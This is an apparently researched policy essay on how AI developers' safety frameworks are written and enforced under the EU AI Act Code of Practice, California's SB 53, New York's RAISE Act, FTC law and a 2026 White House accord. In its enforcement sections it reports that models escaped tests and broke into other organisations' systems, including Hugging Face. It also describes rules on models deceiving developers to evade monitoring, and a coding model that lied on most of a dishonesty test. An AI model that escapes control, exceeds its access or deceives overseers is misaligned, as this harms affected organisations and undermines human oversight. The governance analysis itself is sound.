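- Anthropic's version 2.2, from May 2025, let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival had a dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk.
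- Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on deployment.
- Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

OpenAI's clause has the clearest limits. The company must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change, share information that supports its claim, and stay more protective than the rival. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 80%. OpenAI could relax its filters, but not to 80% or below. OpenAI's minimum level of protection would therefore depend on the weakest developer, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the other conditions.

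A clause about added risk is looser because, if two developers may each run slightly more risk than the other, they can take turns raising it in steps that each look small. Meta's wording has a different flaw. If two companies have models that could help with the same attack, neither model is unique, so the threshold might not apply to either.

The best argument for these clauses is that an attacker will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. If a dangerous model is already available without safeguards, another company's safeguards prevent little harm and may drive customers away. The Frontier Model Forum makes the related point that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But the argument works only if attackers can get the rival's model and it is just as capable. A company that wants to launch has an incentive to conclude that both conditions are met.

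### The argument over flexibility

Developers have been more willing to write safety policies because they can revise them. Few would have accepted permanent limits in 2023, when researchers had little idea how to test for dangerous abilities. A rule written then could have required useless tests for years. Voluntary rules also let companies try different approaches, which others can copy. Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of their 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five most advanced developers. A careful developer that stops while others continue may also lose influence over the industry without making anyone much safer.

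However, a promise is most useful when keeping it is expensive, which is also when a company most wants to change it. Customers, employees and governments cannot plan around a commitment that a company may drop before its next launch. A government that believes companies have committed themselves firmly may also see less need to pass a law, and will have lost time if it later finds that they have not.

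These arguments justify changing some parts of a policy more than others. Uncertain science is a good reason to let a developer change its tests as researchers find better ones, but a poor reason to replace "would" with "may" or to stop naming the people who make decisions. A pledge to pause falls in between. Competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it alone makes such a pledge, as in the case of the two developers who both launch early, but that is an argument for binding all developers, which a company cannot do by rewriting its own policy.

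### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. It commits each company to four layers of control:

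1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biological security and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
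4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

If the companies do all this, they will fill some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. Four of the six signatories had scored 10% or less for a board committee on risk, and none had scored more than 25% for internal audit.

But the four layers specify no capability threshold and no condition under which a company must hold back a model. An auditor who assesses whether controls work "as intended" may, like the chemical industry's certifiers, check them only against the company's own intentions, however modest. The auditors report to the board, not to the public or a regulator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly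 to agree on standards. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments and have safety policies, have not signed the accord.

The accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) is voluntary. Its signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

The government first followed up by announcing a new federal body. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, will coordinate federal policy. Its subject is the risks and opportunities of AI in general, and it is not a check on the companies. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it will consult AI companies, consumers and others and report within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. In June Trump had also ordered a voluntary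 scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, which could give the government some independent knowledge of what the companies are doing.

### When a broken promise becomes a deceptive practice

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy on deception, it has to show three things:

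- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead people.
- Customers who behaved reasonably in the circumstances would be misled.
- The matter is important enough to affect their decisions, such as whether to buy the product.

The Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has for decades used its power over deceptive business practices to enforce privacy policies, including many that companies had no general legal duty to write. In 2011, it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private while repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had broken that order.

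A safety policy could lead to a similar case. Suppose a developer says it tests every model before release to see whether it could help someone with biological weapons, and a bank buys access partly because of that statement. If the developer skipped the tests, the statement is false and may have affected the sale. The signatories of the 2026 accord made a similar statement when they wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory that never hired an outside auditor would find that statement hard to defend.

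The FTC would find it harder to win a case over most of what the policies contain. It would have to show that customers cared about the promise, and few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's safety policy. Where the wording is vague, the company could also argue that it kept its promise. A company that sincerely pledged to pause and later openly withdrew the pledge has probably not deceived anyone who buys its product after the withdrawal.

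The first penalty is also likely to be small, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order, and each violation of that order can then cost the company more than $50,000. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way to recover customers' money. In weighing the gain from a breach against the expected loss, the fine F is therefore often zero the first time, and the developer mainly has bad publicity and the later order to fear. The FTC chooses which cases to bring, and the president appoints its members, so a government that prefers self-policing may have little interest in testing this power on AI developers.

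This kind of enforcement can discourage good policies, because a precise promise exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one. A lawyer protecting a developer from the FTC would advise it to write "may" instead of "will", or to publish less. State laws can counter this by requiring developers to have a policy. Critics have already alleged breaches of one such law, California's SB 53.

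## How does the European Union supervise developers' safety policies?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and limit severe risks, and lets them write their own policies for doing so. No official has to approve the policy or the model before release. But since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, has been able to demand information, test models and require changes. The Commission can also fine developers that break the law.

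### From the AI Act to a developer's own framework

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer of such a model must notify the AI Office without delay, according to EUbusiness.

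Article 55 of the Act gives these developers four duties:

- test their models
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against attackers

The article does not specify which tests are sufficient or how much risk is acceptable. European technical standards take years to write, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which show companies one way to meet their duties in the meantime.

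Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in eleven months. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments contributed to the drafts (Prović 2025, *From Code to Compliance*). The Code appeared on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

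The safety chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments. The first is to write a Safety and Security Framework, in which the developer sets its own thresholds and safeguards. The framework resembles the voluntary safety policies, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the Code's requirements with elements of those policies. A developer can also keep its framework separate from its voluntary policy, as OpenAI does with its document for regulators.

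### What signing changes

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties in Article 55 either way. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories who follow the Code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other methods.

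Under the Act, only companies that follow official European standards receive a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefit of signing the Code by describing it with the same term. According to the Code, following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could still bring a case against a signatory that follows the Code, though it would have to explain why a code it had found adequate was not enough.

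The Commission has to show that a developer broke the Act, for example by failing to reduce a systemic risk. Breaking a promise in a Framework is not an offence in itself, though it would be under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. When the Commission sets a fine, it takes the developer's commitments under the Code into account, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the Code's second draft.

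A company that does not sign the Code must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the same duties. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. Prović expects such companies to face closer scrutiny.

The European Commission listed 28 signatories of the Code in April 2026 and 21 in September. None of the companies no longer listed was a frontier developer. Of the twelve companies that METR counts as having safety policies, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

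Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories either. Some of these companies may have no obligations under Article 55, which covers only companies that offer a model with systemic risk in the EU. Mistral AI, one of the Seoul signatories without a policy, has signed the Code and must now write a Framework if it offers such a model, although it may not have to publish more than a summary.

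### One new model under the Code

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code is training a model above the 10²⁵ threshold. The safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote as part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divides the decisions as follows:

| Stage | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Required contents and deadlines | Thresholds, and the safeguards at each |
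| Identifying risks | Four risks that every developer must cover | Which further risks are systemic |
| Analysis | State-of-the-art tests, and an estimate of probability and severity | Which tests to use, and whether to express the estimate in numbers |
| Acceptance | Measurable criteria and a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable |
| Safeguards | The weakest set of attackers to plan for | Most of the particular measures |
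| Reporting | Contents and deadlines | The argument that the model is safe enough |

The developer must complete its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The Framework must include thresholds, safeguards and a forecast of when the developer will have a model more dangerous than any it has already built.

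The Code requires developers to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Under a purely voluntary policy, a developer can leave one of these out. Anthropic's policy, for example, has no thresholds for cyberattacks. The Code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, a step that Stelling and colleagues found missing from most voluntary policies.

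To analyse each risk, the developer gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a percentage and a sum in euros, or something as loose as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

The developer has the most freedom when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It divides the risk into tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. It must also allow a margin for error, for instance in case the tests missed some of the model's abilities. If a new model could find unknown flaws in well-protected software, one developer might treat any release as unacceptable, while another might accept release to customers whose identity it has checked. The Code does not prescribe either answer, but each developer must justify its choice and hold the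 model back if the risk fails the developer's own test.

The Code makes it harder for developers to loosen these criteria just before a launch, but does not prevent it. CSET argues that developers cannot do this because they set the criteria in advance, but a developer can update its Framework without permission if the new text is still state of the art and comes with a record of what changed and why. The AI Office would see the change within five business days, possibly after the launch.

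The developer chooses most of its safeguards, such as filters or gradual access for selected users, but they must withstand people who try to get around them. It must protect the model against at least insiders and outside criminals. Samwald and colleagues define the outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The developer has to plan for a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more, only if it is among the "other expected threat actors". The security rules do not apply to a model weaker than one that anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little from it.

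By the day of release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report includes the test results and, for each relevant test, at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter report by the release date and the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

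After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm in which the model was involved | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

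The reporting period starts when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in the incident. A developer that monitors its models badly therefore has longer to report, although the Code requires it to look for incidents in sources such as news and police reports. The developer must update the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

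The developer normally updates the Model Report every six months if the model is among its most capable. At least once a year, the developer must also review whether its Framework is adequate and whether it has complied with it, including any breaches and the reasons for them.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. The developer must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive details. It need not publish a report summary for a model that is no riskier than one it has already shown to be acceptable. CSET criticises this because researchers and journalists often won't be able to check the developer's reasoning. Very large platforms, by contrast, must publish their risk assessments and audit reports under the DSA.

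### How the Commission interprets an open-ended duty

Commitment 8 requires developers to define "clear responsibilities" for systemic risk, but does not prescribe one structure for every company. These responsibilities include overseeing how the company handles risk, managing the risks, monitoring the people who manage them, and assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate.

The Code also describes a way of dividing responsibility for risk that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee oversees risk, and executives in charge of areas such as research or products manage it. Another executive, who must not be responsible for those activities, monitors their work. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, reports to the board. A developer can divide responsibility differently, but must then show that its arrangement is appropriate.

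The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, sets out how to interpret this commitment. It follows the usual methods of EU law by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It also considers whether a requirement is proportionate and has a practical effect, and compares the commitment with good practice in other dangerous industries. It then gives developers a list of priorities and a detailed checklist for assigning the four tasks.

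The three methods can give different answers. Suppose a large developer's head of research also monitors the risks of the models her team builds. Her responsibility is clear in the ordinary sense, because everybody knows she holds it. But the context counts against the arrangement, because the Code's model separates the two jobs and relaxes this only for smaller companies. The purpose also counts against it, because she would be checking her own work. The developer would probably need a different executive for each job.

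The EU's approach is close to Coglianese and Lazer's compromise of general rules and non-binding guidance. But the Code's model arrangement does not give the executive who monitors risk, or the head of audit, the power to stop a launch. A chief executive could overrule both, as OpenAI's can under its voluntary framework.

### What the AI Office can do

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the powers to enforce them began a year later. In between, the AI Office worked with developers to help them comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) and an article on the legal website Mondaq describe the powers, which can form a ladder:

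1. The Office asks a developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it can obtain access to the model and evaluate it.
3. It can require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk.
4. In serious cases, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

The Commission can fine developers that break the Act intentionally or through negligence. It can also fine developers that ignore a request, give misleading answers or obstruct an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

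Withdrawing a model can cost a developer more than a fine. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion and earns a fifth of it in the EU from products that use one model. The largest possible fine is €600 million, but losing those sales for three months would cost €1 billion. Withdrawal would also hurt the European businesses that depend on the model, so the Commission would find it hard to justify withdrawal unless the danger were serious.

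### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies.

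Some of the questions were about copyright and training data, and others were about security, the use of outside experts to test models, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

By then, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had gained access to three organisations' systems. On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies more specific questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. According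 to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and developers did not always know what their own models were doing.

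The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

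A formal case would test whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers disagree on this, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies can point out that the Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on sale. The Commission can answer that Article 55 covers systemic risks from developing a model as well as from using it, and that a developer that lets a model escape from a test may have assessed those risks badly. The Hugging Face attack also took place in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

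### Objections to the European scheme

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* argues that the drafting process concealed political choices. While experts were writing the Code, companies and campaigners negotiated over it without knowing what force it would have. The Act describes several of the Commission's powers only vaguely, and nobody knew how the Commission would use them. It could judge the Code inadequate and write common rules itself, or give the Code "general validity", which might make it binding on companies that had refused to sign. Official standards could later replace the whole text.

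The Commission has since settled the most urgent of these questions by finding the Code adequate, and in September 2026 it still described the Code as voluntary. According to a defence of the safety chapter published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the text went through several rounds of feedback and required difficult trade-offs within legal limits. This addresses the complaint about the drafting better than it addresses a related complaint, that the Code lets each developer decide how much risk the public should bear. That is also a political question, and the public may see only a summary of the document in which the developer sets out its decision.

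Critics also suspect that industry had too much influence. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes intense lobbying during the drafting, and some changes suited the developers. Earlier drafts included whistleblower protections, for example, but according to Prović, who works at the AI Office, the final version relies on an existing EU directive that probably would not protect staff in the United States. The Code still mentions a ban on retaliation, but only as one example of a healthy culture. Prović also warns that consulting so many people can become tokenism, in which participants attend but change little.

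However, independent experts wrote the Code, whereas industry associations write the codes in Australia. The experts kept several rules that the companies had not adopted on their own. All signatories must cover the same four risks and give the regulator their test results. CSET judges the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted, though we cannot tell from the text alone who persuaded the drafters to change it.

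Other critics think the duties are too heavy. The Code repeatedly requires "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice, so a developer may have to keep replacing tests and safeguards that most of its competitors still use. The 10²⁵ threshold may also cover too many companies. Prović reports that the drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind, while the threshold covered about 33 models in July 2025. These figures are not directly comparable, because one provider can have several models, but the number of models covered will grow as training runs get larger.

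The Code adjusts the work it requires to the risk. Smaller companies can give less detail, and developers can reuse earlier assessments that are still valid. The Commission can also change the threshold. For a company that spends billions on training, a report costs little, and a delayed launch would matter much more. The Code delays a launch only if the developer finds the risks unacceptable or is not ready to defend its conclusion that they are acceptable.

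The objection most relevant to safety is that the AI Office relies on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and how much computing was used in training. A developer that underestimates its model's abilities could honestly report that the model has reached no dangerous tier.

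The AI Office can check what developers report by asking for a larger random sample of test results or by evaluating the model itself, and the Code requires outside evaluators in many cases. According to Mätzler, the Office has also set up channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from businesses that build on the models. Developers can be fined for misleading answers, which makes lying riskier than under a voluntary policy.

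These powers are useful only if the Office has enough staff with the expertise to use them. The think tank Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommended that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

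## How do American state laws enforce developers' safety policies?

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. If a developer breaks its own policy, the state's Attorney General can sue. The law does not create an equivalent of the EU's AI Office, and it does not assign any state official to test models or judge whether a policy is strict enough.

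OpenAI has become the main test case. A watchdog accuses it of breaking California's SB 53 with several of its models. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over a security incident, but both claims are based on older laws.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue (including that of affiliated companies) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

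The law is about catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
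- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- escape the control of its developer or user

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a policy on these risks. The policy has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the dangers of using models inside the company. The developer also has to report regularly:

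| What the developer reports | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A material change to its policy, with reasons | Within 30 days | The public |
| A new or substantially modified model | By the day of release | The public |
| Catastrophic risks from its internal use of models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| A critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
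| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

The report on a new model must summarise the risk assessments the developer made under its policy, their results, how far outsiders took part, and what else the developer did to follow the policy. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must then explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

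The 30 days start when the developer changes its policy, so the public may not learn of the change until later. If a developer weakens a safeguard in its policy on 1 March and releases a model on 10 March, it must publish a summary that day of how it followed its policy, but it can wait until 31 March to publish the new text and its reasons for the change. For three weeks, readers might think the developer had followed the old policy.

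Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its safety policy, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The law has no rule for counting violations, so the total for a long breach is uncertain.

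Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, publish basic facts about new models and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

### A policy on ten topics, with few minimum standards

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its safety policy, but lets the developer choose the approach. For example, the policy must cover the use of outside assessors, but a developer could write that it consults them when it thinks this would be useful, and then never consult any. SB 53 doesn't require an external audit, though separate laws in California and Illinois address this gap. The EU's Code of Practice also leaves much to developers, but it prescribes four risks to assess, a safety margin and a minimum level of attacker that security must withstand.

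A developer's policy can affect when the reporting duty applies. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and one of the ten topics the policy must cover is how the developer decides which modifications are substantial. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a case where this could matter. Gallagher is vice-president of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them.

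On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its policy, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". The company first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

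A precise policy is easier to enforce. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but under it the Attorney General could compare the number in the policy with the test result. If xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty "low", a violation would have been much harder to prove. SB 53 requires thresholds, but they need not be numerical.

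SB 53 may also discourage careful testing, because it enforces the promised safeguards but leaves the testing to the developer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Under SB 53, a developer with a strict policy would face this pressure from the courts as well as from its competitors.

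Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, defends the law's lack of detail. According to Gallagher, he argues that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. This argument is a better reason to leave particular tests out of a statute than to omit rules on who may overrule a safety team.

SB 53 provides for regular review, mainly of which models and developers it covers. By 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Any change would require the legislature to amend the law.

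### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

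A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights if nobody had been hurt yet. The EU's Code requires developers to report such a theft within five days.

The public learns little from the reports because California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. Officials can, however, pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals once a year.

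Employees may be able to reveal what the reports leave out. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. They can tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

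Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who use it receive monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except those that accuse them personally. Reporting is voluntary, though these protections make it safer.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has much in common with California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to the Californian law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits this minimum standard, which would have applied regardless of the developer's own policy.

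| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

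New York's main addition is an office that can write regulations and must report on developers every year. If the office has enough expert staff, it could notice a weak policy that California's officials have no duty to assess. But a $3 million fine would be small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a safeguard

The Midas Project made its first allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

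OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI told Fortune that the model had completed its full testing process and had not shown this ability.

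Gallagher points out that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If so, the company's tests are weak evidence that the model lacked this ability. She adds that, in the same safety report, OpenAI announced it was "activating associated safeguards" but acknowledged on a later page that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the framework's wording was not ambiguous.

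Under SB 53, the outcome would depend largely on which duty the Attorney General relied on. The ban on misleading statements does not apply to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest and reasonable misreading could be a defence. The duty to comply with the policy has no such exception. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading, the company could be liable under that duty even if it sincerely believed it was following its own rule.

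The dispute also shows how a company can adjust a rule by interpreting it. OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in a document about the model that the rule was supposed to restrain. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified policy with its reasons if this explanation changed the rule, but not if it only clarified what the rule had always meant.

### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

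The watchdog's later allegations are based on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026 with laws such as SB 53 in mind. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, OpenAI promises in this framework to assess every new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each risk receives a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards OpenAI must apply.

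The Midas Project says OpenAI published no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. The published reports on these models also reportedly lacked sections matching the four risks. OpenAI instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI (2026) rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity in the model's safety report.

OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says it invests heavily in assessing risks and publishes the results in its safety reports and frameworks. It also says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

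The watchdog's strongest example is loss of control, which it says the Preparedness Framework does not assess separately. Astra's safety report discusses whether people can control the model and describes a system that monitors it for misaligned behaviour in real time. But without a tier for this risk, a reader cannot tell whether these are the safeguards OpenAI promised in the Governance Framework. The gap has practical importance because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test in July.

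Missing tiers could have several explanations, with different consequences under SB 53:

| What OpenAI did | Possible breach |
|---|---|
| It did not assign any tiers | The duty to comply with its policy |
| It assigned tiers but did not publish them | The duty to summarise the results of its assessments |
| It assigned tiers but did not apply the matching safeguards | The duty to comply with its policy |
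| It used Preparedness assessments that also satisfy the Governance Framework | None, if the published summaries are adequate |

A court might treat the four risks differently. Harmful manipulation is not one of the three dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could argue that the law does not require it to report that tier. The definition does include loss of control, which is another reason the watchdog's case is stronger on that risk.

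### Which document does the law bind?

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", but OpenAI has two documents that might qualify. The Governance Framework is arguably the binding one, because OpenAI published it to address laws such as SB 53. The law's reference to "a" framework gives this argument some support, because it suggests that each developer has only one.

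The opposing argument relies on SB 53's definition of a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework seems to fit this definition, which does not exempt a document because its author considers it voluntary. If a court accepted this argument, a developer could not avoid liability for violating a strict policy by writing a weaker one for the regulator.

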